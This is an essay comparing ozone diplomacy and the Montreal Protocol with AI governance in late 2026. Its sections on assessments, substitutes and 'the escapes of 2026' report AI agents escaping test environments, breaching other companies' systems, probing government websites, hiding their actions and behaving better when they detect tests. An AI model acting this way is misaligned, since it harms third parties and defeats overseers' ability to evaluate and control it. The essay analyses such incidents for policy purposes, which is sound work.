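Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol that year, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own plan. China, India and several Gulf states resisted, arguing that HFCs belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where developing countries then had fewer obligations. They also worried about the price of patented alternatives and whether these would work in very hot weather.

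The scientific case changed little over the next seven years, but the politics and technology changed. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs. European rules had created a market for a car air-conditioning gas that caused much less warming, and Honeywell and DuPont had developed one. As with CFCs, some of the largest producers could now expect to sell the replacement. In 2016 governments and private donors offered $80 million to help developing countries start cutting HFCs early.

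Members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) reproduces the text, which requires countries to reduce their use of HFCs in steps instead of ending it. Developed countries started in 2019 and must cut consumption by 85% by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze consumption in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80%. India and a smaller group of mainly hot countries can wait until 2028 to freeze theirs. Developing countries were given two timetables as a concession to the governments that had resisted longest.

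Few people had heard of HFCs, although climate change was a prominent issue after the Paris Agreement of 2015. Presidents and ministers supplied most of the pressure. Kigali is therefore a good example of making rules without much public attention, but not of experts succeeding without political leaders.

The early results are encouraging. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), an independent record of that month's negotiations, reports that 173 members had ratified the amendment by then. Each earlier amendment has 197 ratifications.

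Together with methyl chloroform, these cases suggest that experts can achieve a great deal once governments share a goal and disagree only about dates, quantities or who is breaking the rules. Experts had much more trouble with methyl bromide, where a well-organised group expected to lose money and had its government's support. The comparison can't isolate the effect of public attention, because governments generally made the easier cuts first. The later problems might have been harder even with heavy press coverage of ozone.

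### The treaty in late 2026

The treaty's members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which NOAA presents as a sign of healing even though this year's hole was large.

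The 2022 assessment's dates for ozone recovery ranged from 2040 outside the polar regions to 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA has posted the executive summary of the 2026 assessment ahead of the full report.

Chemicals that the treaty exempts as raw materials could slow the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the main figures from the study by Reimann and colleagues. Governments had assumed that 0.5% of these materials would leak and that their use would decline, but about 3.6% leaks, and use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be with use at its 2000 level and a leak rate of 0.5%.

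At current rates, these leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. This is later than the 2040 date above, probably because it refers to when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 levels. Ozone outside the polar regions can recover sooner, because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone. Members postponed a decision on raw materials in November 2025.

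At the same meeting, the members imposed a trade penalty on a fellow member for the first time, suspending North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with the others. The treaty's more routine business has also become harder. IISD reports that the budget for running the treaty could fall below its required reserve by 2031 if nothing changes.

Funding was the main issue at the most recent meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the technology and economics panel had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. Members agreed on $695 million, 57% of the panel's lowest estimate, and only $360 million of that was new money.

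Donors had challenged the estimate since July. The panel had calculated the cost of cutting from each country's official baseline, and donors wanted it to use actual consumption, which could be lower. The American delegation called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the panel's figures. The donors had a point, since the fund still held $335 million unspent. But their governments had an obvious interest in a lower number, and the experts could not settle how much of the risk of a shortfall developing countries should bear.

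Members made little progress on monitoring either. Measurements still show more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The meeting asked the scientific panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. In September, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported WMO's warning that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Delegates in Kigali discussed new stations for regions with poor coverage, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them and adopted no decision.

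## Whether AI governance has the groundwork ozone had

When formal talks on CFCs opened in December 1986, delegates already had much of the groundwork for a treaty. They built on it before adopting the protocol the following September. The table compares their position with that of AI governance in December 2026.

| | Ozone, 1985–1987 | AI, December 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | One international report, then forecasts for specific treaty options | Two international reports, with no forecasts for treaty options | Partly in place |
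| Quantity to control | Tonnes weighted by harm to ozone | Training compute, which is countable but changes in meaning, or capability, which is hard to measure | Weak |
| Forum and draft text | UNEP talks with a mandate, a chair's draft and a 1987 target | US–China and UN dialogues, with detailed drafts only from outside government | Mostly missing |
| Producers | The main American producers accept limits, while Europeans resist | Leaders of top American firms want a slower pace, while a presidential adviser objects | Similar, perhaps ahead |
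| Substitutes | Known molecules, few finished products | Narrow systems for some uses, but no proven safer way to build general ones | Weak |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade ban written into the treaty | Very concentrated chip supply, already part of a rivalry | Strong tool, no agreement on its use |

### Two assessments without policy forecasts

In 2023, governments at an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. China is on the list of nominating governments but the United States is not, although American academics and companies took part. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer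 scientist, chairs the report. Britain agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find it a permanent home, according to the British government's page for the first edition, Bengio (2025).

The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It has 40 members, including two each from the United States and China. They serve three-year terms independently of their governments, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published its first report in July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

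Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments faced much the same choice over CFCs in the mid-1980s. Both groups also say testing has become harder because AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The UN panel adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share.

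The work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI feeds into a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Neither group of experts recommends policies, and neither did the scientists at Würzburg. The main difference is that the Würzburg scientists told delegates how much ozone each option would save.

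Atmospheric models connected emissions to ozone loss through known reactions, so modelers could compare policies while keeping the chemistry the same. No accepted model connects a rule on AI to the chance of a disaster, and governments have no agreed forecast of how much risk a limit on training, for example, would remove. The UN panel admits that evidence on whether existing rules work "remains thin".

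The AI experts, though, have worked faster than the Ozone Trends Panel, which took over a year to report. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident from the same summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusions, including that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

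Having two assessments could let governments choose whichever suits them, as they did with ozone before 1985. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of their report partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. This overlap should help keep the two assessments consistent, but a critic could dismiss both as the work of one circle. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

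### Counting operations

The Montreal Protocol could limit weighted tonnes because a tonne of CFC-11 does the same harm regardless of which factory makes it or when. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs uncontrolled.

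A developer with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and in use half the time, would average 5 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a training run would reach the monitoring threshold in under six hours and the level at which the ban applies in about 23 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had and how long they had been running could therefore estimate the largest model it might have trained.

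The proposed limit is so low that the treaty would forbid companies from repeating training runs they have already finished. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both models were already public when the paper was written.

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less restrictive over time, because better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), after five years a developer could stay under the limit and build a model that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. Bengio and colleagues also report that a growing share of recent progress comes after the initial training, including from letting a model use more computing power while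 answering, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Scher and colleagues respond by setting the limit conservatively, allowing governments to change it, and banning research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. The research ban is a major difference from the Montreal Protocol, which never had to restrict chemical research. Governments were counting on chemists to make the later cuts possible.

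### Measuring capability

Governments could instead regulate what models can do. The best-known measure of this is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

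Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", to quote the second half of their title. A test needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and those tasks now take people days. Having two experts each try 40 tasks of 30 hours would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, and newer models might soon make the tasks too easy. METR's earlier test was already nearly too easy in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

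In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at METR's rate. We therefore know the speed of progress better than the level any model has reached, which is what a legal limit would depend on.

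Time horizons also don't scale or add up as tonnes do. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two models that can each do 10-hour tasks are also not equivalent to one that can do 20-hour tasks, so a country couldn't trade one against the other as it could with gases in the treaty's basket.

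Most of the tasks METR can score easily are in software, and models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress at METR's rate.

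The ozone negotiators also had uncertain weights, but even for halon-1301 the higher of their two estimates was only about 40% above the lower. Governments would have trouble writing a treaty around a measure that might be off by a factor of 30. Capability tests seem more useful as a trigger for closer inspection. Governments could use compute to decide which models to examine, and then test results to decide what the developer must do.

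This would still require access to the developer's evidence. METR studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. CFC producers kept secrets too, but their gas escaped into the air, where scientists in other countries could measure it.

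### Dialogues without a target

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

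The dialogue could in some ways do what the informal Leesburg workshop did in 1986. But its participants knew that UNEP wanted a protocol the following year, and they were already comparing specific limits. The American and Chinese announcements commit the two governments to talk, which is closer to where ozone diplomacy was in the early 1980s.

It makes sense to start with the United States and China. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. CFC emissions were less concentrated in the 1970s, when the United States and Western Europe each accounted for about a third. But limits in two countries may not be enough. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the limits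 elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The UN's dialogue includes far more countries, but it is a forum for discussion rather than a treaty negotiation. The General Assembly restricted the dialogue and the scientific panel to non-military uses of AI. Ozone negotiators could at least discuss military uses of halons, and they settled for a freeze.

Governments may also disagree about where to negotiate. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group with many Chinese members, calls for a system centred on the UN and describes China's proposal for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council with only two initial members, the United States and China, to keep the number of parties small enough to change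 the rules quickly.

Their draft is much more detailed than anything the two governments have announced. Intelligence and police agencies would first find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would then track each new chip from the factory and concentrate chips in facilities they could monitor. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training new ones. Governments would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

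Scher and colleagues say the political will for their AI treaty doesn't yet exist, and they offer a version that governments could introduce in stages. Their draft already includes numbers, but governments haven't asked for it or sent anyone to negotiate it. In 1987 Winfried Lang's draft left the numbers blank, but governments had asked for a protocol and sent people to fill them in. A finished AI treaty draft could still save time if the politics changed, particularly because verification would take years to organise.

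### The companies that want rules

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make it possible to slow down, but the letter did not call for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

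In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei supports these limits but opposes a general pause. Similarly, in September 1986 DuPont accepted limits on the growth of CFCs but was not yet willing to give them up.

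David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If an assessment costs $10 million (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends 10%. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would hurt the company with the strongest model most by giving its rivals time to catch up.

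European chemical firms had similar suspicions about DuPont in 1986, with some reason, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer. So a company's motives are a poor guide to whether its proposal would work. Better tests would be whether a small developer could comply and whether the rules would restrain the company that proposed them.

One larger difference from 1986 is that CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their most advanced models. They can accept slower progress if their competitors slow down too, but it is hard to imagine one of them promising to stop making these models, as DuPont did with CFCs in 1988. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this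 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The other difference is the source of the pressure. DuPont supported a treaty largely because it expected the US government to impose harsher rules at home. In 2026, several company leaders are asking for restraint, while an adviser to the president opposes the most detailed plan. Companies that dislike regulation therefore have less reason to accept an international agreement as the milder option.

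### Whether AI has substitutes

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or clean circuit boards, and did not need the chlorine that damaged the ozone layer. Customers of general-purpose AI pay for systems that can do many difficult tasks with little supervision. That same ability makes the systems dangerous if people misuse or lose control of them. Removing the harm while keeping the product is therefore much harder for AI than it was for CFCs.

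Narrower AI systems can replace general models for some uses. The UN panel points to AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and has over 3 million users. Another specialised system has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel finds that such systems work well when the task is clearly defined and good data exist. They can't do the varied office and programming work that companies buy general models for. The situation was roughly similar for CFCs in the 1970s, when there was a cheap alternative for spray cans but not for refrigerators.

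A closer equivalent to HFC-134a would be a safer way of training general models. In its September brief, the panel raised the concern that current methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. A method that produced equally capable agents without these tendencies would keep most of the benefits. Researchers are working on such methods, but in July the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

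It would also be hard to tell whether a substitute was safe. A chemist can see from an HFC's formula that it contains no chlorine, but a developer has to judge a model mostly from its behaviour. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so regulators could approve a substitute that only looked safe.

Regulation could still encourage better methods. Dugoua found that research on CFC substitutes rose steeply only after governments had agreed to limits. In *Chapter 8* of an essay on how to avoid building human-level general AI, Aguirre (2025) proposes strict legal liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers would face less liability for systems without all three properties, which would give them a reason to build controllable tools.

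A limit on compute could encourage companies to learn to build the same models with fewer operations, which would defeat the limit. Scarcity of CFCs similarly taught companies to do the same work with less CFC, but that was the purpose of the treaty. Rules that let developers train more if they met a safety standard would reward safety research more directly, but they would need a standard that models couldn't pass by behaving well only during the test.

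### Chips as a reason to join

Withholding chips could be a stronger penalty than the CFC trade ban. Many companies knew how to make CFC-11, but the UN panel reports that at several steps in making advanced AI chips, the leading company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them.

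The CFC trade measures could make joining worthwhile only once enough other countries had joined. In an AI agreement, a few governments that controlled the chip supply could offer countries a large benefit for joining from the start. Scher and colleagues propose using export controls on chips and the equipment to make them this way, with sanctions for countries that still refused to join.

However, the penalty would take time to work because countries already have chips. At the speed assumed earlier, even 100 chips would reach the proposed training limit in under eight months. A country with a much larger stock could break the limit long after its imports stopped. It could also keep using any model it had downloaded because, as the UN panel notes, the producer can't withdraw it. Cutting off chips would hurt a country's AI industry, but governments would still need to find and monitor the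 chips it already had.

The bigger obstacle is that chip controls are already part of the rivalry between the countries that would have to cooperate. The World Internet Conference paper describes export controls and "technological blockades" as attempts to gain strategic advantage. It argues that the controls haven't stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese institutions have an obvious interest in making this argument, but some evidence supports it. The UN panel counted 35 notable models from China in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States.

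A country could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by accepting the same limits as its members. For a similar arrangement to work for AI, Chinese leaders would need to believe that accepting limits would restore their access to chips, and American officials would have to give up an advantage over China in exchange for verification. Scher and colleagues mostly assume that the two countries have already reached such an agreement and are applying the controls to everyone else.

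### Objections and replies

People designing AI agreements already look to other treaties for ideas. Scher and colleagues connect their draft articles to existing agreements, and the World Internet Conference draws on other areas of international governance. The ozone case is useful to them mainly because governments acted on forecasts, began with modest limits and had a procedure for tightening them.

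Sunstein's view of the ozone treaty suggests one reason for doubt. He thought American firms were already moving to safe alternatives to CFCs, whereas restricting advanced AI could mean giving up large benefits in medicine and science. Supporters of limits can reply that existing AI would remain available, and that the later CFC cuts also looked expensive before regulation created a market for substitutes. This is only partly convincing, because chemists in 1987 knew which molecules to try as substitutes.

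A single violator could also do far more harm with AI. The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s could have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by a few years, and governments had time to find the source. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one secret project could cause irreversible harm. They argue that advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a small foam factory. That holds only if training continues to need so much compute, and they acknowledge that better algorithms could undermine their plan.

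AI also changes much faster than the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol required a review at least every four years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would increase about 10,000-fold between reviews. Defenders of the comparison can answer that an AI treaty could copy the method on a shorter schedule, as the UN panel has begun to do with its briefs. But an ozone adjustment took six months to become binding, and even in that time the horizon would more than triple.

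Finally, experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Ozone science was also uncertain in 1985, when that year's assessment found no significant worldwide loss and stated doubts about its own models. But nearly all of those models predicted some loss if CFC emissions kept growing, and they differed mainly in how much. The UN panel's September brief describes how people could lose control of AI agents but doesn't predict that they will. Governments negotiating over AI would therefore have much less agreement about what happens if they do nothing.

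## Whether a single discovery could bring about rules on AI

Many people who work on AI governance expect some event to settle the disagreement over how dangerous advanced AI is. The worst risks are still forecasts, which most voters and ministers find hard to take seriously. An incident that did real damage, or clearly showed that worse was possible, would make the danger concrete. Governments might then accept costs and cooperate with rivals in ways they would not because of a forecast alone. Some people hope for such an incident. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

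The ozone hole is often cited as a single discovery that brought about rules. In 1987, two years after the discovery, 24 states and the European Community agreed to halve the main CFCs. The introduction to Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode about lessons for AI, instead describes the discovery as leading to a 1987 agreement among "all 198 UN member nations" to phase out the chemicals, and omits the decade of work before the discovery.

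People who argue that a warning shot would bring about rules on AI rarely explain who would respond to it or what measures would be ready to adopt, though past shocks suggest that both matter.

### Four shocks and the agreements that followed

Writers on AI often compare the ozone hole with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and COVID-19. The four cases differ in how much cooperation followed.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Other governments sent observers and revised their training and emergency plans, but they did not negotiate a treaty. The harm had not crossed a border, and American rules could fix the faults that caused it.

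The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other when one happens. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed lawyers and engineers, and had the Soviet Union as a member.

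COVID-19 did far more damage than either accident. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and finished it in 2025, without the United States and with the rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria still unsettled. Nobody can enforce the agreement.

These cases suggest that a shock is more likely to lead to an agreement when a trusted institution already exists, everyone can see what caused the harm, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests roughly align, and a workable response is ready.

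| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Only after the signing | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Expected | Yes |
| Interests aligned | Little reason to act | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Response ready | Within the US | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in 5 months | CFC cuts agreed in 28 months | Weak agreement after over 3 years of talks |

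The Montreal Protocol, the most famous success on the list, came about with two of the five conditions only partly met. In 1987 DuPont had promising molecules to replace CFCs but few finished products, and scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. The case therefore fits the pattern less well than people usually suppose. Comparisons of this kind tend to assume that DuPont already had profitable alternatives, and that these turned it from an opponent of regulation into a supporter.

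Four cases are also too few to test five conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations are missing, and with only two prompt binding agreements nobody can tell which conditions were necessary. Anyone filling in the table knows how each case ended and may be tempted to call interests "aligned" wherever a treaty followed. The selection also favours famous events, and leaves out both treaties that governments made without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, and little-remembered shocks that led to nothing.

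After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, governments adopted only a non-binding action plan, even though the accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the same international agency was available. Perhaps they felt less need for a treaty because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered warning and assistance.

The agreements also made very different demands. The Chernobyl conventions require governments to report accidents and make it easier for them to help one another, but they did not close any reactors. The Montreal Protocol made countries give up something they were using. Chernobyl is therefore a better precedent for a duty to report AI incidents, like the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, than for limits on AI training.

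### Measurements, accidents and displays of capability

The phrase "warning shot" covers events that have little in common. The ozone hole was a hidden harm. Ozone over Halley Bay had been thinning for years, and people found out only because somebody had kept records. Chernobyl was an accident. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, hurt nobody but showed Americans what Soviet rockets could do.

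People react differently to a measurement, an accident and a display of capability. Specialists usually hear about a measurement first and can argue about the instruments, as they did in 1985. After an accident there are victims, investigators and a search for someone to blame. A display of capability interests investors and generals, who often want the same capability for themselves. Sputnik frightened the United States, which responded by trying to build better rockets. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

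An AI equivalent of the Halley Bay record would have to reveal a danger already building up in systems people were using, before anything went badly wrong. For example, researchers might discover that widely used agents had been taking unauthorised actions unnoticed for months, or find evidence inside a model that it was pursuing aims it concealed during tests. Records from several companies might show that AI was doing most of the work of improving AI, while people checked less and less of it.

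The Halley Bay figures were convincing partly because staff had measured ozone there since 1956. No comparable record exists for AI. If companies report five times as many incidents next year while AI agents do ten times as much work, the reported rate will have halved, but the headlines will be about the increase. If companies have also started looking harder, the actual number of incidents could have risen or fallen. A regular count with a fixed definition of "unauthorised action" would solve part of this problem, but somebody would have to start it well before the discovery.

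The companies are in the best position to make such a measurement, because most records of what agents do are on their computers. Outsiders can sometimes see the traffic that agents send to a website. In September Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any impact, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Like the British team in 1984, Transluce had a worrying reading from one place and needed someone with a wider view to confirm it.

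A government might not accept a discovery about AI made in a rival country. The British finding of the ozone hole held up because NASA's satellites also recorded the loss, using different instruments. A Chinese official who saw evidence from inside an American company could not repeat the measurement, and might suspect an attempt to slow China down. American officials would have the same suspicion about Chinese evidence. Tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, would help because laboratories in both countries could run them.

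All countries share one ozone layer, but a fault in one company's AI model may be absent from another's, and developers can say that their next model will fix it. To persuade governments, researchers would probably have to find the same fault in models from several companies and at least two countries.

### What ChatGPT's release changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. The release mainly demonstrated what AI could do. Thousands of people signed open letters about the risks of AI, several governments founded institutes to test it, and European legislators amended their draft AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 produced only a non-binding declaration.

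The European Union turned the attention to ChatGPT into binding rules because the Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, so legislators could add to an existing text. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. But ChatGPT's release also led companies and investors to put far more money into building similar systems, and the companies did not wait for the rules to become enforceable. The Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, nearly four years after the release.

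### The escapes of 2026

The disclosures of 2026 are a better test of the argument because they are close to what many people meant by a warning shot. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon reports that the agents appeared to have obtained only public information, but that in one case they posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

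OpenAI responded by slowing down. It announced a first pause in August, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked that pause to the model's escape. In late September it again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, according to Condon. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company presumably lost something by taking these steps, but it set the terms and decided for itself when to resume.

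Members of Congress also drafted bills quickly. A proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models appeared on 23 July, the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Solender (2026) described this in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* as a rare moment of cooperation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. With the November elections close, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before them had essentially gone.

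Another group of senators was working on a bipartisan safety bill. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse writes that people familiar with the talks told the news site Semafor that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been the senators' main prompt. If so, an insider's warning moved these senators more than the breaches did. Similarly, in 1974 the public took little notice of Molina and Rowland's paper until the two chemists called for a ban.

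President Trump resisted new limits on AI, saying on 29 September that he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). But on the same day he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. They promised outside audits and tighter controls to stop AI from entering other systems without permission, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The promise of tighter controls looks like a direct response to the summer's incidents.

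The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes three serious proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the government has moved further in practice than Trump's speeches suggest, though a later president could drop an informal practice much more easily than a law.

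The European Commission has come closest to enforcing binding rules. Its AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

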